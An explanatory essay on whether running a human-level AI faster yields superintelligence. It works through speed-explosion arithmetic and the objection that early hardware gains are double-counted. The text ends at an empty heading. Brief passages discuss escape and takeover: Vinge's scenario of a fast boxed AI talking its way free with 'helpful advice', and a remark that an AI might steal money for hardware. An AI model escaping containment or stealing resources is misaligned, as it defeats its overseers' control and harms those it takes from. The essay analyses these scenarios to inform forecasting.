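# Whether running a human-level AI faster produces superintelligence, and whether early speed gains are already counted in the first AGI

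## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) described several ways a machine might far surpass human thought. Speed is the easiest to picture, since most people have seen a program run faster on a newer computer. People disagree about how much extra speed would add once an AI had roughly human abilities.

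The argument for the claim supposes that engineers build an AI that thinks as well as a capable person. Because the AI is software, its owners can run it faster by buying more or better chips. This takes only money, not new insight into intelligence, and they soon have a mind that does a year of thinking in a month, then in a day. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his version, in which a project might grow by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) just by buying hardware.

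The objection is that this counts the same speed twice. The engineers would already have been using fast hardware while their AI was still worse than a person, and that speed would have helped make it human-level. Only speed gained after that point is new, and in the short term there may not be much of it.

In a comment thread under the post *AI boxing for hardware bound agents* on the forum LessWrong, two participants assume very different starting speeds. One expects the first human-level AI to run at about human speed on a machine that costs $10 million or more, and to accelerate from there with Moore's law, the long-run trend towards denser and cheaper chips. The other imagines an early system that runs at 500 times human speed and reaches 1,000 times by making better use of its processor's cache. At one doubling every 18 months, the rate mentioned in the thread, a machine that starts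 at human speed needs more than thirteen years to reach 500 times that speed. The difference between the two views depends almost entirely on the starting speed, for which neither participant had a measurement.

### What "human-level" includes

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Writers differ on whether it must also work at a human pace and cost no more than a human wage, and they often don't state their position.

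Two published definitions of "high-level machine intelligence" differ on whether price counts, and neither mentions speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses a definition from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, under which a machine qualifies if it can do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts (2014, later updated), a research project on the future of AI, quotes the definition used in expert surveys from 2016 and 2022, in which unaided machines "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The word "better" may still imply speed, since hardly anyone would call a machine better at an hour's job if it took a month.

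Suppose a machine takes seven days to do what a professional does in one, and costs as much as a hundred professionals. Under the wording about professions, it may well count as human-level. If its owners then make it seven times faster, the whole gain comes after AGI, but it only brings the machine up to a professional's speed. Under the wording about cheaper work, the original machine was not yet AGI, so the sevenfold gain is part of reaching AGI, as the objection claims. Part of the disagreement over whether speed "counts" is therefore about which point to call AGI, and no experiment will settle that part.

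Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought that an AI with human abilities at any cost could plausibly arrive years before one at the price of a human. AI Impacts was more hesitant, concluding that useful inferences about the delay between the two are hard to make. Few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay, but an early human-level AI might also be much slower than a person.

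*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes cost indirectly in its definition of AGI. The AI must be able to "readily" perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. An AI that is good enough to perform a task can automate it only when there is enough computing power to run a copy in place of every person who now does it.

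An AI's skills improve at different rates, which complicates both the claim and the objection. If "human-level" means at least human in everything, an AI reaches that level only when its weakest skill does. By then, as Grace points out, many of its other skills are far beyond human level; arithmetic already was when she wrote. The first AGI might therefore do much of its work very fast from the start. The objector would then be right that nobody added the speed afterwards, but the machine would still be formidable.

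### Takeoff, and three ways to be superintelligent

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Bostrom sorts it by duration: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6* also gives the formula he uses to think about it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

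Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, the claim about speed is that hardware has low recalcitrance, so a modest effort, such as buying more computers, yields a large gain.

Davidson's takeoff starts earlier than Bostrom's. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them, which is about where Bostrom's begins. A "three-year takeoff" under one definition is therefore no evidence for or against a three-year takeoff under the other. The meanings of "slow" and "fast" also vary. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a slow takeoff is one in which early AIs speed up AI research a little and later ones speed it up a lot. In a fast takeoff, a single key insight might take AI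 from far below the human level to that level or past it.

As for where takeoff leads, Bostrom defines a superintelligence in general as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He then distinguishes three forms, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote word for word:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
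- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

The definition of speed superintelligence does not specify how much faster "much faster" is, or whose mind is to run faster. Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum refers to a "typical human mind", but a thousand years of typical thinking may be worth much less than a thousand years of Newton's. More important, a machine that qualifies as a speed superintelligence does not necessarily meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence. Conversely, Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that an AI on limited hardware could think at human speed and still be qualitatively smarter than humans.

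*Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarizes Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a smarter one. This is a weaker claim than saying speed alone is enough, and it depends on how much a fast mind of human quality can get done.

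### One fast worker or ten ordinary ones

"Faster" has at least three meanings in this debate. Serial speed is how fast one copy of an AI completes steps that must be done in order. Throughput is the total work all copies do per unit of time. The pace ratio is the time a skilled human needs for a given task divided by the time the AI needs to produce work of the same quality.

A task might have ten steps that each take an ordinary skilled worker an hour. Each step after the first might depend on the result of the one before, or all ten might be independent.

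| | Ten dependent steps | Ten independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary worker | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One worker at ten times the speed | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Ten ordinary workers | 10 hours | 1 hour |

Ten ordinary workers can match one worker who is ten times faster when the steps of a task are independent, but when each step depends on the one before, only one of the ten can work at a time. The fast worker has a pace ratio of 10 on both tasks, while the team has a pace ratio of 10 on the independent steps and 1 on the dependent ones, so the ratio depends on the task as well as the worker. It also depends on the quality of the work. If the fast worker needs five tries at every step, the task takes five hours and the pace ratio falls to 2.

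Now suppose the fast worker and the team both have ten separate tasks, each with ten dependent steps. The team members take one task apiece, and both sides finish in ten hours, so throughput is the same. But the fast worker has the first result after an hour and can use it to choose what to do next, which is often the main purpose of a result in research.

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one person would. *Superintelligence 5* adds that a group also spends effort on communication, and suggests that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do at least as well. The one doubt it raises is that a group holds different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could also try different approaches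 one after another.

### How a language model uses its chips

Most of today's leading AI systems have a language model at their core. A language model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce an answer, the computer passes the text so far through the weights, obtains a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In this basic procedure, an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, which must run one after another because each pass needs the token chosen in the one before. When the model reads a document, the chips can process the tokens side by side because they are all there from the start.

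Many recent models also generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a problem in this way.

Training sets a model's weights. The chips run the model over enormous amounts of text, and often practice problems, while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. For a large model, this occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computation per answer, but every answer requires more. The ratio between the two for an AGI is guesswork. According to a comment under *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the default in Davidson's model is that training an AGI takes about ten trillion times as much computation as running one for a human work year. Davidson calls the training requirement highly uncertain. But even if the ratio is several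 orders of magnitude smaller, whoever can train such a system can run a great many copies of it, which writers on AI call a hardware overhang.

What can those chips buy? Suppose a laboratory has ten times as many as one copy of its model needs.

It can run ten copies. Throughput rises tenfold and serial speed does not rise at all.

Dividing the arithmetic for each token among more chips can make one copy of an AI faster, but clock speed is a misleading guide to how fast it will think. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's observation that neurons peak at about 200 cycles per second and a modern microprocessor at about two billion, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. They warn, however, that clock speed alone does not characterise a processor and that the brain does far more in parallel. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for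 AI, has about 564,000 units that multiply and add. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon to give every weight its own unit. Each unit therefore has to process many weights in turn for every token, which takes a great many clock cycles. Adding chips leaves fewer weights for each unit, but the chips must also exchange results, so ten times the chips will generally give less than ten times the speed.

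The laboratory can instead pay for the model to think longer, generating ten times as many tokens before it answers. The answer may well be better, but it arrives later unless faster hardware makes up the time or the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

"Just run it on more hardware" can mean running the AI faster, running more copies or letting it think for longer. Only running it faster fits Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence. Running more copies leads towards the collective form, while longer thinking gives up speed but may improve quality. A chip used for one of these can't be used for the others at the same time.

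### Three questions for the evidence

Whether speed alone amounts to superintelligence depends partly on the definition and partly on whether a mind of human quality, given enough time, can do what vastly smarter minds do. If such a mind can never solve some problems, however long it works, then a very fast AGI is very productive but doesn't meet Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence.

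How much unused speed remains when the first human-level system arrives depends on how fast the system already runs and how much faster its owners can make it within months or a few years. Someone could be sure that a thousandfold speedup would produce superintelligence and still expect the system's speed only to double.

*Superintelligence 6* cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon limit the pace. For example, an AI that designs a drug trial in a minute instead of a month saves about a month, but the patients take just as long to respond to the drug.

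## Theoretical arguments that speed alone is enough, and their limits

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the example of a fast mind to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman AI locked up. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of its own time, he thought, a prisoner that fast could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters.

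Vinge called this kind of mind weakly superhuman. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is plausible because one week at that rate is about 19,000 years. The same paragraph contains one of the best-known arguments for taking fast minds seriously and the best-known objection to equating speed with intelligence. Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock. He imagined running a dog's mind at high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

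Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge gave speed a larger role. Natural selection tests an invention by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans to change the world as radically as humans did. One participant in a later debate, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, objected that progress had already sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the "cycle speed" of human brains. This shows that progress depends on much besides thinking speed. But it also supports Vinge's view a little, because it means that brains of the same quality can get vastly further when they have more time and more knowledge to build on.

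*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) forecast that faster hardware alone would turn the first human-level AI into a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. If hardware speed doubled every 18 months, the AI would think twice as fast after the first doubling and become weakly superintelligent after a few more, even if nobody improved its software and it learned no new skills. Five doublings would take seven and a half years and make it 32 times faster. The paper's general definition of superintelligence was much the same as in Bostrom's later book, but he never argued in the paper that a sped-up ordinary mind would meet it. In a 2005 postscript, he described a human brain emulated on a fast computer as weakly superintelligent, and said that people might later create strong superintelligence by enhancing its design.

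Bostrom considered larger speedups in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed come to 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without sleep. But the example only works for a thesis that a person could write from books and reasoning, without new experiments.

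### Einstein on a supercomputer

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives the most concrete version of the argument. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, used about 0.5 petaflops, or half a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time, China's TaihuLight, could do almost 100 petaflops. Alexander imagined Google developing a human-level AI on a machine like AlphaGo's, and the Chinese government then moving the program to TaihuLight.

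He considered two possible effects of the extra computing power. It might make the AI smarter, as larger brains tend to go with greater intelligence across species and among people. Or the AI might have exactly the same thoughts as before, two hundred times faster, and only this second possibility concerns speed alone. If an AI as able as Einstein made one revolutionary breakthrough every five years on the old machine, it would then make one about every nine days on the new one.

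Alexander's example starts with a human-level AI but switches to an Einstein-level one. The calculation assumes a mind that makes breakthroughs at a known rate, then multiplies that rate. An average physicist makes no revolutionary breakthrough in a forty-year career. Running 200 times faster would turn that career into 8,000 years of average physics, and whether that would produce relativity is the question in dispute.

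The argument also has three premises about the world. The first is that a computer two hundred times more powerful is available when the AI arrives, which would be false if the objection about early speed gains were correct.

The argument also assumes that the program speeds up in proportion to the hardware. A rating in petaflops adds up what all of a supercomputer's processors do at once, and a program that can't use them all together won't run two hundred times faster. Its owners could instead run two hundred copies, which would still produce a breakthrough every nine days on average, but each one would take five years. Ten breakthroughs that each depended on the one before would take the fast Einstein three months and the two hundred ordinary Einsteins fifty years.

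The remaining premise is that thinking takes up all five years. If a tenth of that time went on something the computer couldn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments, a breakthrough would come about every six months. Physics would then advance only about ten times faster, even though the computer ran two hundred times faster.

Alexander then supposed that the AI works on AI research. At the start of the year it makes a breakthrough every nine days. Each breakthrough makes it about 10% faster, and by the end of March it makes one every second. An older argument with simpler numbers shows why the breakthroughs come closer and closer together.

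### The speed explosion

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, traced this argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quoted a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that AIs of human ability then take over. The first doubling still takes two years. But the AIs now run on the faster machines and do the next two years of work in one calendar year, then the next in six months:

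2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Each term is half the one before, so the total never passes four years. After ten doublings, the AIs run at 1,024 times their starting speed, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. At the four-year mark, their speed would be infinite. Alexander's example is also a geometric series. If the first breakthrough takes nine days and each later one takes a tenth less time than the last, all of them together take 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days.

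Hutter thought the laws of physics would probably rule out a literal infinity. But he wrote that computers were so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. If engineering difficulties stopped the process well before that point, he expected something more like a past jump in economic growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, or even less spectacular.

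A more serious problem is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes more work than the last, the sum changes a lot.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Years until speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 |
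| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |

In the last row, ever faster researchers do ever more work just to keep computers improving at the old rate.

The sum also treats all the work as thinking. Suppose that six months of the first two-year doubling go into building factories and making chips, and that this time never shrinks. The doublings then take 2, 1.25 and 0.875 years and level off towards six months each. Four years after the AIs take over, they are four times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. Hardware would still improve much faster than anyone has seen, but without an explosion. The argument also needs enough AIs to replace the whole field of chip research on the day they reach human ability, and it needs them to move onto each new generation of chips at once.

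All the speed gains in this argument come after human-level AI, so it doesn't count them twice. But the first doubling takes two years, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect little extra speed in the short term.

According to Hutter, a 2010 analysis of the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers combined this speed explosion with an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines. The combined argument is stronger, but it no longer depends on speed alone being enough.

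### What a faster mind gains

Hutter also asked who would notice the extra speed. If an agent, meaning anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its environment both run faster by the same factor, their interaction doesn't change. Members of a simulated society running a million times faster would have no way to tell unless they could observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

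If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but receives less new information per hour of its own time. Hutter expected this to improve its decisions, though he suspected a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each action and less time to think about it.

For example, a share trader who receives one price per second would have almost seventeen minutes to think between prices if she ran a thousand times faster. She would base each trade on the same prices as before and far more analysis, so it should be at least as good. But at some point she would finish the analysis and could only wait for the next price.

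The trader could also use her speed to trade sooner, after the first price instead of the sixtieth. Sandberg (2018) warns that fast decisions are not necessarily better, because they may rest on little data. Whether a faster mind decides better therefore depends on whether it can wait for more data without losing out, and a trader with equally fast rivals often can't.

Speeding up an agent is equivalent to slowing down everything else, and a commenter under *Superintelligence 5* used this to imagine a humanity that ran ten times faster. To these people, crops would seem to grow ten times more slowly, sunlight would seem ten times weaker and smelting would seem to take ten times as long. Email would hardly change, and services, which make up most of a modern economy, would be held back much less than manufacturing. The commenter expected a burst of growth as industry reorganised around its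 faster workers, then a slowdown. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that speed helps an activity roughly to the extent that the activity consists of thinking.

Extra thinking time also helps only if the method can use it. Hutter noted that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but in realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and more speed can't improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes a search no real computer could complete, so extra speed always brings a player a little closer. Hutter doubted that humans are close to the ceiling in life as a whole, but he couldn't rule it out.

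### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh generalized Vinge's dog example. He argued that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and he saw no reason to expect computers to become more intelligent simply by becoming faster. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Walsh was arguing against runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh didn't argue that AI would fail to surpass humans.

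The argument proves that speed alone does not make every mind superintelligent. Extending it to a human-level mind requires a further claim, made in a 1998 draft *FAQ* on superintelligence, that there could be minds no human brain would match at any speed, just as no speedup makes a dog's brain equivalent to a human one.

There is good reason to doubt that step, because humans accumulate knowledge in a way dogs do not. People write things down, teach each other and start from where the last generation stopped. Over a thousand years, this has repeatedly produced ideas that nobody had at the beginning, without any significant change in the brain. If a fast human-level AI could do this by itself, it might get from medieval physics to modern physics. However, those thousand years involved many millions of different people in constant contact with the world. The big step up from dogs to humans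 is also hardly evidence that there are no more steps, and Hutter found no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) offered two replies to Walsh in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. One is brain emulation, presumably because the sped-up mind would then be a human's rather than a dog's. The other comes from Kaj Sotala, who works on the risks of advanced AI.

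*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) draws on the psychology of expertise. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to look for, what will happen next and what to do, without weighing all the options. Psychologists call the stored knowledge that makes this possible a mental representation. A novice reasons through the options laboriously, and often still does badly because he doesn't know which facts matter.

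This partly supports Walsh, since a novice who reasoned a thousand times faster would presumably still consider the wrong facts. But people build these representations through practice with feedback, and a fast mind could get through a career's worth of practice in days if the feedback came fast enough. In chess it can, because a player can play against herself at any speed, but a weather forecaster has to wait until the next day for feedback, even though that feedback is excellent.

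In some fields even unlimited practice might not help. Sotala cited a comparison by the psychologist James Shanteau in which chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly, largely because they seldom get clear feedback on their judgments. Long-range political forecasts may be close to impossible for anyone. But Sotala didn't think humans were near the limits of prediction in general. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away, mostly without special knowledge of the subject.

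Sotala's reply works for a mind that can already learn what people can learn. Some of what seems like higher-quality thinking in an expert comes from practice, and a faster mind can practice more in the same time. Speed doesn't help the dog, which can't form the representations that chess requires, and it wouldn't help a human-level AI with a subject that required representations human minds can't form.

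### Running any program by hand

One theoretical argument that speed alone is enough starts from the fact that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program. If a superintelligence is a program, a person could carry out its steps too, though very slowly. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* therefore asked whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than an ordinary mind that is radically faster.

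*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a mailing list post, had already explored this idea using poodles. It described training twenty of them to follow the elementary steps of a computer, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output, and then emulating their brains on an enormous machine. If a bored dog made a mistake, the other nineteen would outvote it. The poodles would run a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius, and the group as a whole would perform feats of genius.

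Yudkowsky (1997) disagreed in *Re: Genius dogs*, replying that the program is what is intelligent, whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the steps. This seems right. Poodles that solved a physics problem by carrying out a program wouldn't understand physics any better, and a clerk who executed a superintelligent program by hand might not understand any of its output.

For a fast mind that works alone, the difficulty is obtaining the program. One commenter in the reading group imagined giving an extremely fast computer to a monkey, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. A human-level mind could do better than a monkey, but blind search would not take it far. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit, so a millionfold speedup would let a mind that tried them all search programs only about twenty bits longer, which is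 less than three letters of ordinary text.

Other commenters argued about accuracy. One had emulated a simple computer by hand in a class and concluded that even a massive team of people would struggle to emulate anything larger. Another answered that redundancy can correct mistakes. If three people each get 5% of steps wrong, independently of one another, at least two of them will be wrong on the same step less than 1% of the time. A mind with enough spare speed can do every step three or more times. Speed can therefore make up for carelessness much more easily than for not knowing which program to run.

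The group's most useful answer compared the effects of continued improvements in speed and in quality. Making a mind 10% faster makes every task 10% faster, whereas a better method can suddenly make one hopeless task easy and leave most others unchanged. If a new method cut a calculation from a million years to an hour, matching it through speed alone would take a speedup of almost nine billion times. In principle, speed can replace quality on any problem for which the mind already has a working method, but in practice the speedup required may be far beyond what hardware could offer.

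### Which tasks speed could make superhuman

Speed alone is enough for tasks that a capable person could finish with enough time and the information already available. A fast human-level AI could read every document in a lawsuit before the next morning's hearing, check a proof of several thousand pages, or rewrite an old banking system over a weekend. This would require no new discoveries about intelligence, yet no person or ordinary team could match the AI.

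A sped-up AI could also learn more than any person has time to. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* expected people who ran ten times faster to collect degrees in medicine, law and several sciences, but he was unsure whether many more of them could write a coherent hundred-page document. A mind that had studied for a thousand years might see connections between fields that specialists miss, which would be hard to distinguish from higher-quality intelligence from the outside. Nobody knows how much that much study would help, because no person has ever done it.

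Speed adds much less when a mind has to wait for information from the outside world, or when the possibilities multiply so quickly that a mind running a million times faster could still check only a tiny fraction of them. It doesn't improve play in a game that people already play perfectly, and it can't solve a problem that requires a concept the mind is unable to form. A fast mind might get around that last limit by designing a smarter one, but the gain would then come partly from the better design, as it would if Vinge's dog had its mind rewired as well as sped up.

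Whether a very fast human-level mind would count as superintelligent in Bostrom's general sense depends largely on how many problems of that last kind exist. They seem impossible to count, because anyone who could describe the missing concept would already have it.

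## The argument that earlier speed gains are already counted

The arguments for speed all assume that a large speedup is available once someone has built a human-level AI. In October 2014, members of the reading group on Bostrom's book asked why that would be true.

Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI that could read very fast would learn a great deal soon after its owners gave it access to the internet. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asked how anyone could have such an AI without its having already read most of the internet as a weaker AI learning to read. The commenter made the same argument about hardware. If a new human-level AI needed very little hardware, its owners could cheaply buy a lot more, but it would be odd if they weren't already using a lot, since extra hardware helps and can partly make up for poor software. Neither reading the internet nor adding hardware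 requires human-level intelligence, so developers would probably do both long before they reached that level.

According to another comment in the thread, spare hardware and unread text would probably have "been used up already" by then, and would be one-off gains anyway. Hardware in general would probably keep improving quickly, but that is just as true for any other software project.

In the thread under *AI boxing for hardware bound agents*, the participant who expected the first AI to run at about human speed applied similar reasoning to speed. Researchers would know the algorithms well in advance, and the major players would race to build hardware fast enough to run them, so the winner's machine would be only just fast enough. People would also have powerful sub-human AIs by then, so the new AI would get no "free boost" merely from being software. The participant predicted dramatic upheaval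 over years, not weeks, but acknowledged that if the first human-level AI ran 500 times faster than any person, the sudden takeoff would already have happened.

### Why Tomasik treated speed differently

Brian Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, begun in 2014, summarizes six arguments for a rapid takeoff from Bostrom's book and replies to them, playing devil's advocate for a gradual takeoff. His reasoning against two of the six is much the same as the reading group's.

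He doubted that an AI could suddenly gain the ability to read the internet. If an AI that read like a ten-year-old came after one that read like a six-year-old, he asked, why hadn't the earlier one read the internet? Even cruder programs were already extracting information from web pages when he wrote. Companies tend to scale up a product as soon as it shows modest gains, because those gains may be enough to win a market.

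The other argument was that spending on hardware would surge once an AI had shown its value by reaching human level. Tomasik could imagine spending rising by a factor of 10, or perhaps 50 in an arms race like the Cold War. Fifty times the hardware would run fifty human-level AIs instead of one, which didn't seem decisive to him. He also expected the surge to start earlier, since companies and militaries would be unlikely to ignore an AI of almost human intelligence.

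Tomasik came to a different conclusion about speed. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, with output rising in proportion, would be worth 10,000 engineers. He expected there to be far more human AI developers than that, so one such AI would not outweigh them. But with enough hardware, it could copy itself until the copies did far more thinking than all the human experts together. He called speed and copying "perhaps the strongest arguments" for a takeoff that people would experience as rapid.

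He added several qualifications. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that faster minds would bring a single jump in output rather than permanently faster growth. AIs slightly below human level might act quickly on people's behalf, and if much of society already ran on fast computers, speed would give no single project a special advantage.

Tomasik's two conclusions are compatible because a later AI has much less to gain from rereading the internet once earlier AIs have learned from it, but it can still benefit from the speed those AIs already had. If AIs have taken their steps a thousand times faster than people for ten years, the first one to reach human level can have that speed too. It might therefore be a very fast human-level mind, even though nobody made anything faster on the day it arrived.

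### A calculation with the pace ratio

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, makes the objection more exact. The pace ratio of an AI on a given task is:

pace ratio = human time × AI steps per second / steps the AI needs

Suppose a skilled person takes about one step per second and finishes a task in an hour, using 3,600 steps. An AI takes 1,000 steps per second but needs 3.6 million steps, 1,000 times as many, because it explores many dead ends that a person would avoid. The AI also takes an hour, so its pace ratio is 1.

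Ten years earlier, the same program might have run on chips that managed only 10 steps per second, and the task would have taken it 100 hours. Chips have since become a hundred times faster, and the AI needed all of that improvement to match the person. Anyone who now says that the AI is as good as a person and also a hundred times faster has counted that improvement twice, which is the mistake described in the objection.

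But the same chips could have led to a much faster AGI. Suppose the old program couldn't do the task however long it ran, and engineers then found a method that does it in 36,000 steps. On chips that take 1,000 steps per second, the new program finishes in 36 seconds, so its pace ratio is 100 on its first day. All the improvement in chips still came before the AI reached human level, so there is no further speedup from them to add. The objection is correct in both cases, but the AI works at human pace only in the first.

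What happens next depends on the ratio's starting value and growth rate. The table compares an assumed growth rate of fourfold per year with the older rate of one doubling every 18 months.

| Pace ratio when AGI arrives | Years to a ratio of 10, at fourfold a year | Years to a ratio of 1,000, at fourfold a year | Years to a ratio of 1,000, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 19.9 |
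| 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| 100 | Already there | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Even if speed grows fourfold each year, an AGI that starts at human pace takes about 1.7 years to become ten times faster and about five years to become a thousand times faster. This supports the view that speed adds little in the first few months. Still, five years is a short time for such a change, and an AGI that starts at 100 times human pace reaches 1,000 times in less than two years. The objection is therefore a reason to expect limited speed gains after an AGI arrives, but it doesn't show that the AGI starts at human pace.

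### Definition, incentive and trend

People can have at least three different reasons for saying that earlier speed gains already count.

Some people base this argument on the definition of "human-level". If the term includes working at a human pace, then whatever brought an AI up to that pace was part of reaching AGI. This is true, but the definition sets only a minimum, so an AI with a pace ratio of 500 also meets it. An AI doesn't have to pass through a ratio of 1 first, since it may be unable to do a task at all until a new method lets it do the task very fast.

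The incentive version of the argument is that developers compete and hardware helps, so they will already have bought as much as they can usefully run. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies this argument to the idea that AIs, like brains, might improve disproportionately with size. If extra hardware brings such large gains, developers should be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of ability. It would be surprising if they left a cheap improvement until the end. Tomasik quotes a forum user who argued similarly that anything that could help a nearly human-level AI write programs would probably already be among the tools that human programmers use.

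This is a good reason to doubt that developers will have much idle hardware, but it doesn't determine how fast their AI is. A laboratory that spends its whole budget may end up with a slow AI if it trains a very large model, or a fast one if it trains a smaller model for longer.

The search for improvements may also be incomplete. *Computing overhang*, on LessWrong, says that large AI projects can fill a supercomputer with deeper searches or more parallel work, but that this is probably not the best use of the machine. A project can therefore use all its hardware and still waste much of it. In the *AI boxing* thread, one participant claimed that people would have found most of the easy improvements by the time AI reached human level. Another replied that this would require the easy improvements to run out at about the same time as AI reached human level. That didn't happen in chess, where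 programmers who were not superhuman kept improving programs that had already reached human level.

How much faster the first AGI could be made depends on how much hardware it already uses and how well its software is already optimized. In one optimistic estimate, a forum participant imagined a first AI that ran on $100 million of hardware. A government could spend $100 billion, a thousand times as much, while engineers made the program a thousand times more efficient. Together these would yield a millionfold gain in two years or less, which the owners could use for speed or for more copies. Another participant asked why engineers wouldn't have done most of this optimization before the AI reached human level. The hardware gain could also be smaller than estimated. If the first AGI already ran on $10 billion of computers, the government's $100 billion would buy only a tenfold increase.

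Some projects could still get much more hardware after building a human-level AI. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* noted that the AI might earn or steal the money for it on its owners' behalf. The commenter thought this would matter to nine people in a basement, but much less to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The trend version of the argument is that a forecast can count the same speed gains twice. Suppose that AI systems have become four times as productive every year, with faster chips contributing a factor of 1.6 and better software a factor of 2.5. A forecaster who extends this trend for three years after AGI expects a 64-fold gain. If she then multiplies by 1.6 three more times to account for faster chips, she gets about 262. She has overestimated the gain by a factor of about four, because the trend already included faster chips.

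This version rules out a bonus for ordinary progress in hardware, but it allows for a change in the trend, for example if fast AIs take over the research. To predict how fast the first AGI will be from a trend in how quickly AIs improve, a forecaster also needs to know how fast today's AIs work on the tasks that matter.

### Hardware overhang

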